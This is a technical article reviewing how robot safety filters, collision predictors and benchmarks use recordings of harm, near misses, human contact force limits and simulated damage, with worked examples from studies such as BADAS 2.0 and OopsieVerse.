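An embedding of hundreds of numbers has too many possible values to calculate $V$ exactly, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate it by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error. The trials take place inside the world model's predictions, so no real objects are broken or spilled in this step. The same training also produces a fallback policy that picks the action with the highest $V$, without needing demonstrations of how to recover.

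The filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If $V$ of the predicted embedding is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. In the example, the filter would allow the gentle pull and override the hard one, but only if the world model predicts that a hard pull makes the glass fall.

### Experiments on toppling and spills

Nakamura and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, a problem with a known exact solution. They tested 250 starting points from which the car could stay safe. The filter, using camera images and the car's heading, kept the car safe in 240 of them. A similar filter with access to the car's true position did so in 246.

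In the harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one failed attempt, the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. $V$ had already turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip.

The task policy was trained with a penalty for toppling, but it still knocked over a red block in 36% of 50 attempts. With the filter, it toppled the block in 20% of attempts and completed the lift safely in the rest. With so few attempts, the true improvement could be anything from almost nothing to about 33 percentage points. A competing filter that estimated the risk of failure reduced toppling to 22%, but only at a setting that left 70% of attempts unfinished.

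The experiment on a real robot arm used an open bag of Skittles. To get a policy that would spill them, Nakamura and colleagues recorded people lifting the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. A policy trained on those demonstrations spilled sweets from an unsealed bag in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced this to four runs, three of which spilled only one sweet. A better policy, which gripped the bag in the middle, spilled one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it, so the filter did not interfere with it.

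The results depended on a lot of data about one bag. Of the world model's 1,300 training recordings, 1,000 showed random movements, 150 showed careful lifts and 150 showed deliberate spills. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the world model needs some unsafe data, such as these spills.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on unfamiliar bags. It still prevented spills when the Skittles bag was green or purple, or when a black cloth covered the table, but it failed with classic and peanut M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer. They suggest that the encoder recognised the similarity between the bags, but the predictor had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. A household robot could fail in the same way if it had seen many tumblers break and then picked up a wine glass.

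Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. When the training data for the simulated car contained no right turns, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. This is a reason to collect near misses as well as harm events, since near misses show successful escapes.

A filter trained to prevent spills doesn't protect against crushed fruit. *AnySafe* uses random images from the dataset as stand-in failures during training, so that a user can later supply a picture of whatever the robot should avoid, without retraining the filter. Similarity between raw embeddings often didn't match which scenes a user would consider alike, so the method adds a small network, trained with supervision, that emphasizes the features relevant to failure. The world model still has to predict which actions lead to the scene in the picture.

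### Hazards the camera cannot see

In Kim and colleagues' other experiment, the filter with only a colour camera let a pan of wax on a hotplate overheat in 85% of trials, while the filter that also had an infrared camera always lifted the pan in time. They call the colour-only filter's problem an estimation gap, because the embedding does not reveal whether the wax is too hot even now. The rice experiment has a prediction gap, in which the embedding shows a spill but not that one is coming. To measure an estimation gap, they estimate how much of the uncertainty about the safety label the embedding removes:

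$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label $Y$ before seeing the image $X$, and $I(Y;X)$ is how much seeing the image reduces it. A score of 0 means that the image gives no information about the label, and 1 means that it fully determines the label. For overheating, the colour image scored 0.22 and the infrared image 0.80. The gap in plain accuracy was much smaller, at 87% against 97%, because most images were safe and guessing "safe" was usually right.

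The colour-only filter sometimes detected danger and took over while the wax was still well below the limit, but its fallback policy usually left the pan on the hotplate. In one recording of the robot lifting the pan, the colour-only world model wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat anyway. If the model predicts the same outcome for lifting and waiting, the fallback policy has no basis for choosing to lift.

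An extra sensor can help even if the robot has it only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a third model that received colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model's embedding still contained little information about the temperature (a score of 0.15), so the filter lifted the pan at widely varying temperatures and usually earlier than necessary. The model had apparently learned that lifting prevents overheating, but not how to tell when the wax was getting too hot. That was enough because lifting the pan early did no harm. If the right response to a hazard depended on the hidden quantity, the robot would probably need the sensor during deployment too.

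For the rice, Kim and colleagues made the filter more cautious without changing the world model. They used conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from known failures, and aimed to miss no more than about 12% of spills. The colour-only filter then had to reject any movement with a predicted spill risk above 2%, while the filter with a touch sensor could allow movements with a predicted risk of up to 24%.

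| | Colour only | Colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle: rice spilled | 14% of 50 trials | 14% of 50 trials |
| Empty bottle: pouring motion allowed | 18% of 50 trials | 60% of 50 trials |

Calibration therefore gave both robots the same spill rate, but the colour-only robot paid for it by refusing most harmless movements.

More video would not fix this. If a full bottle looks exactly like an empty one, a colour-only model can learn from extra recordings only how often bottles are full. Half of the bottles in this dataset were full, so even a perfect model could do no better than give a steep tilt about a 50% chance of causing a spill. Touch is the natural addition for many household hazards. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) extends a benchmark of world models to touch because vision cannot reliably reveal contact, force or slip.

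A prediction gap is easy to miss in offline tests. On recorded rice data, Kim and colleagues asked both world models to predict 16 steps ahead, and a classifier judged whether each outcome was safe. Both models had an F1 score of 0.99, presumably because most cases were easy. When they disagreed, the model with touch was right about three times out of four. Comparing a model with a better-equipped one on the cases where they disagree is therefore a more sensitive test than comparing their overall scores.

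### When safe and unsafe states look alike

Calibration can make almost any filter miss few dangers, but a filter that refuses every action also meets that standard. An assessor therefore needs to know how many safe actions the filter makes the robot give up. Mootz and colleagues found a way to measure how much of that loss comes from the embedding.

They take recorded transitions, each consisting of a starting state and an action, and label them by whether harm followed. They then group transitions with similar embeddings and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe transition. If cell $j$ holds $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ unsafe transitions, the overlap is

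$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 safe and 100 unsafe transitions in four cells:

| Cell | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 2 |
| C | 200 | 28 |
| D | 100 | 70 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse cells B, C and D to refuse all the unsafe transitions. It then also refuses 600 safe transitions, so the overlap is 60%. The same argument proves the general result, because refusing every unsafe transition requires refusing every cell that contains one, including the safe transitions in that cell.

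In this example, the filter refuses half of the rejected safe transitions because of only two unsafe ones. If it is allowed to miss 2% of the unsafe transitions, it can accept cell B, and the share of safe transitions it refuses falls from 60% to 30%.

The bound doesn't apply directly to a trained classifier, which can make different decisions within a cell. The bound also depends on how finely the assessor divides the data. If each cell held a single transition, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. Overlap is therefore most useful for comparing encoders on the same data with the same number of cells.

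Mootz and colleagues used it to compare three encoders in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball towards a goal past a block that moved between episodes. They also trained a classifier on each encoder's embeddings and calibrated it to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| Embedding used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
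| The world model's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The world model's, with safety labels added to its training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

With no filter, the ball also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of all episodes and the block in 11%. The separate encoder cut these rates to 6% and 1%.

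The world model's own embedding contained almost no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The two embeddings in a pair were about 100,000 times closer together than those of scenes from different pairs. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, although the block was plainly visible in the images.

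That filter still met its overall target of missing about 2% of dangers, because most dangers came from the walls. It missed 15% of the dangers caused by the block. A kitchen robot's filter could similarly meet a 2% target while missing nearly every danger involving fragile glasses, if those were rare in the calibration data. An assessor should measure the miss rate separately for each kind of harm.

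Under this definition, adding unsafe recordings cannot reduce the overlap if the encoder, the cells and the safe recordings stay the same, because it can only add to the cells that contain danger. The new recordings would make the measurement more accurate. To reduce the overlap, an engineer would have to use them to train a better encoder, or add a sensor if the images don't contain the necessary information.

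### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

Nobody can record every way of breaking things, so another approach is to keep the robot away from situations unlike those in its world model's training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* illustrates the problem with a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a forbidden area. When the proposed actions led into that area, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere, so an ordinary latent safety filter would have accepted the plan.

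The paper's remedy is to train several small networks to predict the next embedding. Their predictions, which agree where data are plentiful, tend to disagree where data are missing. The filter treats any transition with too much disagreement as a failure, in addition to the failures people have labelled. It then computes $V$ as before, so the fallback policy steers away from both kinds of failure.

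The filter's threshold comes from recordings held out of training. Calibration limits how often the filter flags a familiar transition as unfamiliar, but it can't guarantee that the filter will detect every unfamiliar transition, since there are by definition no examples of those to calibrate on.

In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. The table shows the results over 1,000 starting positions.

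| What the filter avoids | Failures | Unfinished attempts | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Labelled failures | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar transitions, after training only on successes | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Labelled failures and unfamiliar transitions | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Adding the check for unfamiliar transitions cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary filter, but it overrode about five times as many actions. Some of those actions were dangerous, so the 38% override rate isn't the share of safe actions refused. The rise in unfinished attempts from 1% to 8% shows the drawback more clearly. A cruder measure of uncertainty cut failures to 18% but left 28% of attempts unfinished.

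The method also worked on a real robot arm playing Jenga. The training data had 720 recordings, 90 of which were failures. In replays of 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, the uncertainty-aware filter prevented more collapses than the ordinary one.

A model can make a wrong forecast even in a familiar situation, as the rice bottle example shows. To a colour-only model trained on hundreds of tilting bottles, another one would be entirely familiar. The networks might all give the same uncertain forecast, but the filter is designed to measure only disagreement caused by missing data, so it offers little protection against hazards that the camera can't see.

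Of these tests, the one with a filter trained only on successes is closest to the case of a robot whose data contain no harm. That filter reduced failures from 41% to 28%, which is useful where failures are too dangerous to record. Adding labelled failures to the training data lowered the rate to 20%, so even a filter that works by avoiding what is unfamiliar benefits from some examples of harm.

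## Adding real recordings of harm and near misses

Engineers can get more real recordings of harm by keeping the failures their robots already produce, searching the recordings of a large fleet, or staging events.

| Source | Main costs | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping existing failures | Storage, labelling, privacy checks | Shows the mistakes of today's robots, often in places cleared of fragile things |
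| Searching a fleet | The fleet itself, and people to check what the search finds | Favours events that the search method already recognises |
| Staging events | Equipment, breakages, ethical approval if people take part | Staged events look unlike accidents, and nobody can stage a serious injury |

### Keeping failures that already happen

The easiest recordings to obtain are of failures that would have happened anyway, during testing, debugging and everyday use. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) urge companies, laboratories and benchmark organisers to stop discarding these recordings and to agree on file formats, failure categories and privacy rules for sharing them. They particularly want recordings of failures that look like progress, such as a robot reaching its goal but hitting something on the way.

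Tests of robot policies are a good first source of recordings. In RoboArena, a multi-site benchmark, an evaluator picks a task and runs several unnamed policies on the same robot from similar starting positions. The evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 100 and explains in writing why one attempt was better than another. This produces good and bad attempts at the same task in the same room, which are close to the matched clips that a frozen probe needs.

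As in other recordings made without a human operator, mistakes are probably common but breakages rare, because evaluators have to protect their equipment and can stop a robot before it breaks something. The log should show when a person stepped in, because otherwise a near miss looks like an ordinary unfinished task.

Robots that run all day produce too much video to keep. A robot can instead hold the last minute of video in memory and save it when a motor torque jumps or a person presses a button. The button is necessary because the robot's sensors may not detect a scratch or a slow leak.

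### Whether failure recordings improve reward models

Tian and colleagues also tested whether failure recordings are useful. They studied reward models, which score recorded attempts at a task. Engineers use the scores to train policies and to choose between candidate actions, so scores that don't account for damage can lead a robot to cause it.

They compared three reward models with RoboArena's evaluators. ReWind learned from the demonstrations in Open X-Embodiment. For a successful video of $T$ frames, training pushed the score $r_t$ of frame $t$ towards the share of the video that had passed, and the score $r_t^-$ of an artificially altered copy towards zero:

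$$\min \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(r_t - t/T)^2 + (r_t^-)^2\Big]$$

GVL prompts a vision-language model, here GPT-5, to analyse the frames and then score them. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned on automatically generated labels of task progress. The table shows how often the models ranked two attempts in the same order as the evaluator.

| Task | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Pick and place | 72–77% |
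| Reorienting objects, pouring | Low to mid 60s |
| Using tools | 52–62% |
| Guessing | 50% |

In another example, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising the score. One possible reason is that ReWind's training objective rewards frames that look like the later part of a successful video, and a lid close to the table looks like that whether or not it has just hit a bowl.

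Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of common failures helped little. Adding videos of those failures raised agreement by about 8 points on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where the mistakes were obvious, but didn't help with tool use. Adding a score for every moment of each failed attempt raised agreement by about 10 points on pouring and tool use.

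GVL itself produced these moment-by-moment scores. For each pair of attempts, the researchers had it generate ten sets of scores and kept one that ranked the attempts as the human evaluator had. They then used the worse attempt's scores from that set as the example. The method therefore needed only one human judgement per pair to create a detailed penalty.

The experiment doesn't show how much failure data a model needs. The descriptions summarised failures on the same tasks as the test, so the gains may not carry over to new tasks. The comparison also varied only the failure examples, and videos of successes might have helped too. Agreement with people covers clumsiness and unfinished work as well as harm.

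### Four objections to collecting bad behaviour

One of the four objections Tian and colleagues answer is that vision-language models have already seen plenty of accidents on the web. They reply that web data are a poor substitute for recordings of robots with human judgements attached. Their results support this. GPT-5 has presumably learned from many descriptions and pictures of spills, but GVL kept raising its score while a robot spilled nuts beside a plate.

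The problem could also be that the models lack sensors rather than data, since a camera can't measure force or temperature. People judge these attempts accurately without such measurements, which is a convincing reply for a lid hitting a bowl, but not for overheated wax or an opaque bottle of rice, where people watching the video would fail too. RoboArena's evaluators may also have watched the robot in person and noticed things the cameras didn't record. Having other people rank the attempts from video alone would show how much this matters.

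A third view is that collecting failures is too expensive and dangerous, and that engineers should measure the model's uncertainty instead. Tian and colleagues respond that without examples of bad behaviour, nobody can estimate how often a model approves it. The block-pulling experiment with uncertainty-aware filters supports a middle position, because avoiding unfamiliar states helped even without failure data, and adding labelled failures helped further.

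The last alternative is to write explicit rules, for example in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the lid never touches the bowl". Rules are easy to check and need little data. Tian and colleagues accept that rules could complement learned rewards, but point out that they have been hard to extend to the variety of the real world. A limit on contact force is easy to write down, but a rule against tearing a napkin requires a way to recognise a torn napkin.

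### Collisions from Nexar's dashcams

Few robot companies have enough machines to search for rare accidents, so the best example comes from cars. Nexar's dashcams save a video when their motion sensor detects hard braking or sudden acceleration. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes how annotators reviewed hundreds of thousands of these videos and labelled each as a collision, a near-collision or normal driving. The public dataset contains 400 collisions, 350 near-collisions and 750 normal clips, most of them about 40 seconds long.

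The trigger provides useful harmless examples because the normal clips should also contain a jolt, so a model can't tell them from the others just by detecting sudden braking. But the trigger misses any collision too gentle to set it off, and a home robot brushing against a toddler might be just as gentle.

Moura and colleagues narrowed the dataset further by keeping only events that involved a car or truck and threatened the front of the filming car. They excluded pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, animals and stationary objects, so the public data contain no collisions in which a car hits an unprotected person.

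To protect privacy, the team also blurred faces, number plates and dashboards, deleted the sound, and left out videos that began or ended within 100 metres or two minutes of the start or end of a trip. This last rule probably excludes many accidents in driveways and car parks. A similar rule for household robots would exclude all their recordings, since they never leave the home. Deleting the sound would also remove one of the clearest signs that a glass has broken.

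For each eventful clip, ten annotators marked the event and the moment when danger first became recognisable. The dataset uses the median of the event times but the second-latest of the danger times, because annotators disagreed so much about when danger began. On average, danger became recognisable 1.6 seconds before the event. In Zhou's comparison of ten public dashcam datasets, only Nexar's labels the danger time, which is more useful than the moment of impact for a model that has to act in time.

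### BADAS 2.0: searching with an earlier model

Nexar later automated much of the search. Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Beep*, ran their collision predictor, BADAS 1.0, over millions of unlabelled drives. Professional annotators reviewed every clip that scored above a threshold and confirmed or rejected the label. When a confident prediction was wrong, the team kept the clip as a harmless training example, to teach the next model not to flag similar clips.

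The team also ran a second search that didn't use the model's score. Nexar's Atlas platform indexes driving footage by location, weather, time of day, road type and visible objects. The team used it to find clips of animal crossings, junctions at night, overtaking, rain, snow and fog, and sent those to annotators as well.

| Labelled videos | BADAS 1.0 | BADAS 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions and near-collisions | 20,000 | 24,100 |
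| Hard braking | not listed | 34,900 |
| Other harmless driving | 20,000 | 119,500 |
| Total | 40,000 | 178,500 |

The dataset more than quadrupled, but the number of collisions and near-collisions rose by only a fifth. Of the 138,500 labelled videos added, about 4,100 showed one, or one in every 34. If checking a video takes one minute, finding each event would have taken someone more than half an hour, even with a model choosing many of the candidates. The team also wanted harmless examples, so finding the events alone may have taken less time.

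BADAS 2.0 raised fewer false alarms, as expected after adding so many harmless clips. On Nexar's competition test, the share of harmless clips that set off an alarm fell from 10.9% to 4.6%, and mean AP rose from 0.925 to 0.940.

Goldshmidt and colleagues built a separate test for rare events, with 888 clips in ten groups. Early-warning recall is the share of events that the model flags before they happen. The paper gives only percentages, so the event counts below are inferred from them.

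| Group | Events | BADAS 1.0 | BADAS 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 109 | 66.1% | 78.9% |
| Infrastructure (fences, poles, etc.) | 32 | 68.8% | 90.6% |
| Pedestrians | 79 | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| Cyclists | 30 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Motorcyclists | 25 | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| All ten groups | 435 | 85.5% | 91.3% |

BADAS 2.0 gave early warning of 25 more events than BADAS 1.0. Of these, 14 involved animals and seven involved infrastructure, the two groups that BADAS 1.0 handled worst. Results for pedestrians got worse by a single event. Goldshmidt and colleagues think that some animal collisions will remain unpredictable because the animal enters the road with almost no warning.

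The average warning time before a pedestrian collision also fell, from 1.68 to 1.32 seconds. According to the paper, average warnings get shorter because better models can catch late-developing events, which pull the average down. That can't explain much of the drop for pedestrians, since both versions caught nearly the same number of pedestrian events. BADAS 2.0 may need stronger evidence before it issues a warning, which would also reduce false alarms.

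The new data may not account for all of the improvement. BADAS 2.0 also has a component that forecasts the scene one second ahead, and the team changed how they trained it. The paper doesn't report results for the new design trained on the old data, which would have separated the effect of the data from the effect of the design.

### Events that the search model misses

Searching with a model favours the kinds of event it already detects well. If a fleet records 1,000 collisions with cars and 20 with animals, and the search model flags 90% of the car collisions and 40% of the animal collisions, annotators see 900 car collisions and eight animal collisions. Animal collisions fall from 2% of those recorded to 0.9% of those in the new training data, so the next model could be even worse at detecting them relative to car collisions.

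This is a realistic concern for BADAS. The public version of the first model missed a much larger share of animal events than of car events, and even the commercial version gave early warning of only two-thirds of the animal events in the new test. Atlas was essential because it could find a deer on the road whether or not the model flagged it as dangerous. But Atlas can find deer only if someone thinks to search for them and the index recognises them.

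The test set has the same weakness, because Goldshmidt and colleagues also used BADAS 1.0 and Atlas to find its events. An event that both searches missed can't appear in the test set, so recall over all real events could be lower than 91.3%.

Two separate searches allow a rough estimate of what both missed. If the first finds $n_1$ events, the second finds $n_2$ and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

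$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

For example, if a model finds 60 animal collisions, a search by scene finds 40, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 120. Together the searches find 80, so about 40 are still missing. This assumes that an event found by one search is no more likely to be found by the other. If both searches are more likely to miss events in dark footage, the true total is higher.

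Auditing a random sample of unflagged recordings is a slow way to find rare events, but it can reveal a kind of harm that nobody thought to look for. Operators of household robots could also collect reports from owners, who will notice a broken vase even if the robot didn't detect it.

### How much unlabelled driving video helped

BADAS 2.0 also shows that ordinary footage can help when harm labels are limited. Goldshmidt and colleagues wanted a model small enough to run in a car, but Meta had released V-JEPA 2 only in larger sizes. They pretrained their own 22-million-parameter encoder on 2.25 million unlabelled dashcam videos, using a method like V-JEPA 2's.

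| Small model | AP on rare events | Harmless clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.693 | 35.5% |
| Pretrained on driving video | 0.974 | 20.6% |
| Also trained to copy the large model | 0.984 | 9.1% |

Pretraining raised AP from 0.693 to 0.974 without using collision labels. The score without pretraining was still well above chance, which is about 0.49 because 435 of the 888 clips contain an event, so the paper's description of it as near-random is too harsh. Training the small model to copy the large one added little to AP but more than halved the false alarms.

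A robotics company could try the same thing with its uneventful recordings before paying for thousands of accident recordings. It would still need some labelled examples of harm, since the pretrained encoder had to learn from labels which scenes were dangerous. The experiment doesn't show that driving video is better for pretraining than general internet video, because it compared the pretrained encoder with a network that had no pretraining. The large BADAS 2.0 model started from V-JEPA 2's general video pretraining and had a higher F1 score than the best small model, 0.964 against 0.926.

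More labelled data helps, but with diminishing returns. Goldshmidt and colleagues found in the BADAS 1.0 paper that AP rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of labelled videos, so each doubling added about the same amount. The difference between the public and commercial versions on Nexar's test set works out to about one point of AP per doubling.

### Staging contact between robots and people

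Staging harm to objects is fairly easy. A laboratory can film matched pairs of glasses, one that breaks and one that doesn't, and record the actions, force and sound at the same time. However, staged events are less realistic, and detectors that Schneider and colleagues trained on staged falls did much worse on real ones.

Injuring people to film it would be unethical, so researchers have instead measured how much contact people tolerate. These measurements underlie the limits in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces the limits partly to a study of 100 healthy adults that measured when slow pressure began to hurt at 29 places on the body. For brief impacts, the specification allows at least twice the force. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, a safety standard for industrial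 robots, includes the limits unchanged.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the force limits for slow contact, which include 65 newtons (N) for the face, 130 N for the forehead, and 140 N for the chest and for the hands. They also give the formula that converts a limit $F_{\max}$ into a maximum speed:

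$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}},\qquad \mu = \Big(\frac{1}{m_H}+\frac{1}{m_R}\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, $m_H$ is its effective mass and $m_R$ is the robot's effective mass. The specification estimates $m_R$ as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus its load, so an empty arm with 8 kg of moving parts counts as 4 kg. With the specification's values for the body, this arm could touch a free hand at up to 0.71 metres per second, but a face at only 0.16. A hand trapped against a table can't move away, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its mass as infinite, which lowers the limit to 0.26.

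A video may show which body part the robot touched and whether it trapped that part, but it doesn't show the robot's mass or the force. Even the speed and mass aren't always enough to calculate the force. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) drove two robot arms into a measuring device and found that the force varied by more than 100% depending on where in the workspace the impact happened. The specification's formula greatly overestimated the force of some impacts and underestimated others. Measuring the force directly is safer, and ISO (2023) has published a method for this, ISO/PAS 5672.

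The largest recent study with volunteers shows why these experiments produce so little useful video. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) tested 112 people at 28 places on the body and made about 29,000 observations. They increased the force until the person felt slight pain, using a pendulum for impacts and a hand-cranked device for pinching, so a video of the tests would show no robot. It wouldn't show a natural reaction either, because straps and cushions held the body part still and the volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense up.

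Behrens and colleagues set the study's proposed limits at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, the level at which about three in four people would already feel slight pain. They cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at roughly three times the force that first causes pain, so contact above a limit is not automatically a harm event. Zanella and colleagues add that reliable data on mild injury hardly exist, because most estimates come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents.

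The volunteers were also of working age. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested an even narrower group of 40 healthy men. Neither study covers children, who may live with a household robot.

Researchers can test much harder impacts with dummies. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a wheeled robot into a child dummy 14 times and an adult dummy five times, at 1.0 to 3.2 metres per second. At 3.1 metres per second, they estimated a 14% chance of serious head injury to the child, and a 50% chance of serious chest injury when the robot was at its heavier weight of 133 kg. Direct impacts to the child dummy's head and chest at up to 1.5 metres per second showed no significant risk of serious injury.

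Cameras filmed every impact in these tests at 25 frames a second, and the fastest ones also at 1,000. The sensors captured more detail, taking 20,000 readings a second. At 3.1 metres per second, the robot moves 12 cm between ordinary video frames, and only a sensor inside the child dummy could measure the 28 mm compression of its chest. Nineteen clips of two dummies are also far too few to teach a model what collisions with people look like, and a dummy doesn't flinch, step back or put out its hands.

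A recording of such an event that stops at contact would leave out the most dangerous part, the fall afterwards. In seven of the 14 trials with the child dummy, hitting the ground carried a risk of serious head injury above 50%.

The best use of these measurements is probably to select and label other recordings. A robot with a force sensor could save its video whenever contact exceeded the limit for the face, which is the lowest. People could then label the body part and any visible injury. This would collect real contact with people at low forces without anyone staging it.

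### Near misses compared with completed harm

Goldshmidt and colleagues treat near-collisions as positive examples when they train BADAS, reasoning that drivers avoid accidents far more often than they have them. Near misses are also cheaper to record with robots than accidents are, since nothing has to break. Combining collisions and near misses makes sense for a model that gives warnings, because the seconds before each look much the same.

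A latent safety filter needs different labels because it has to learn from which states the robot can still avoid failure. Suppose a glass tips and the gripper catches it. If annotators label the tipping glass as a failure, the filter will learn to block every action that tips a glass, even when the robot could easily recover. It is better to label the state "safe" and mark the near miss separately, so that the filter can learn from the catch.

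Near misses can't replace recordings of completed harm, because they don't show the harmful outcome. A world model trained only on clips of glasses being gripped, wobbling or being caught can't learn from them that a glass breaks on a tiled floor but may survive a fall onto carpet. An encoder trained on the same clips would have no examples of broken glass to learn from.

Near misses also over-represent dangers that leave time to react. Moura and colleagues note that many of their clips show only a few frames between the first sign of danger and the event, too few for a human driver to respond. Events that fast will more often end in collisions, so a model trained only on near misses could learn that danger always develops slowly enough to escape.

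Labels for near misses are also less reliable, because annotators must judge what would have happened otherwise. For example, BADAS 2.0's annotators had to separate near-collisions from 34,900 cases of hard braking.

Researchers could train one model on 350 collisions from Nexar's public data and another on its 350 near-collisions, with the same normal clips in both training sets, and test both models on new collisions. If the second model did nearly as well, robot companies could collect mostly near misses for their warning systems and keep recordings of actual harm for training world models.

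## Adding simulated damage and generated video

Finding recordings of real harm is slow, and nobody should stage a serious injury. A simulated robot can drop a thousand plates overnight, and a video generator can show a plate falling in a kitchen where no robot has ever worked. But this footage is only as accurate as the simulator's or generator's model of damage. Engineers write the simulator's model as formulas and thresholds, while a video generator has to learn its model from other recordings, which may contain as little harm as the dataset it is meant to supplement.

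### Health values in OopsieVerse

OopsieVerse, the household benchmark by Balaji and colleagues, adds simulated damage to two robot simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa. The robot and each tracked object have their own health value, which starts at 100 and can fall to 0. An object with several parts, such as a cabinet with a door, has the health value of its most damaged part.

At each step of the physics calculation, the software splits every contact force on a part into two components. One lies along the direction in which the part is accelerating, and the other is at right angles to it. Knocks and falls mostly produce the first, while squeezing mostly produces the second. The totals over all contacts are $F_\parallel$ and $F_\perp$, and the part loses this much health in that step:

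$$d = \Lambda\,\max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\ 0)$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the part is to knocks and to squeezing. Contact does no damage until the weighted load passes the threshold $E$, and $\Lambda$ sets how much health the part loses for each unit of load above $E$.

Suppose $F_\parallel$ is 25, $F_\perp$ is 20, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, so the load is 35. With a threshold of 20 and a scale $\Lambda$ of 2, the object's health falls by 2 × (35 − 20) = 30 in that step. If the same load continues, its health reaches zero in the fourth step. The formula doesn't include step length, so a simulator with shorter steps would destroy a squeezed object sooner unless the engineer lowered $\Lambda$.

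Heat and liquid damage objects in a similar way. An object loses health when its temperature leaves a permitted range or when too many drops of liquid touch it. A laptop tolerates 20 drops, and 40 drops destroy it in a single step. Only OmniGibson simulates heat and liquids, so all damage in RoboCasa comes from force.

People set the thresholds by hand, and some look arbitrary. In the settings that Balaji and colleagues list, a wineglass has a threshold of 15 and a scale of 100, so a load of 16 destroys it at once. A beer bottle has the same settings, although a wine bottle has a threshold of 50. Balaji and colleagues want a reasonable proxy for unsafe contact rather than an exact model of each material, and they advise users to start from a similar object's settings and adjust them. They report no comparison with the forces that break real objects.

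### How often GR00T completed tasks without damage

Balaji and colleagues used the benchmark to test GR00T, an NVIDIA robot policy that takes images and written instructions. They did not train it further on these tasks. An attempt counted as damage-free only if the robot finished the task and nothing lost health.

| Simulated task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
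| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Pick up a scrubber | 28% | 8% |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% |

The paper reports 30 attempts per task, but every rate is a multiple of 4%, which fits 25 attempts better. If there were 25, GR00T opened the microwave door in 23 of them and caused no damage in one of those 23.

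The strict pass mark explains some of the gap, since losing a single point of health was enough to fail. It can't explain most of the gap for the microwave door, where health averaged only 34. The result shows that a task-completion score can miss a great deal of forceful contact, but it doesn't establish how often GR00T would ruin a real microwave, because the health scale uses thresholds set by hand.

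The item-to-microwave task shows the opposite pattern. All completed attempts were free of damage, but average health over all attempts was 29. If the completed attempts stayed at 100, the failed ones averaged about 12, so most of the damage happened in attempts that an operator collecting demonstrations would have thrown away.

### Labels without pictures of damage

Health in OopsieVerse is only a number, and Balaji and colleagues deliberately left the simulators' physics unchanged. A wineglass whose health reaches zero still bounces and rolls like an undamaged one instead of cracking or shattering.

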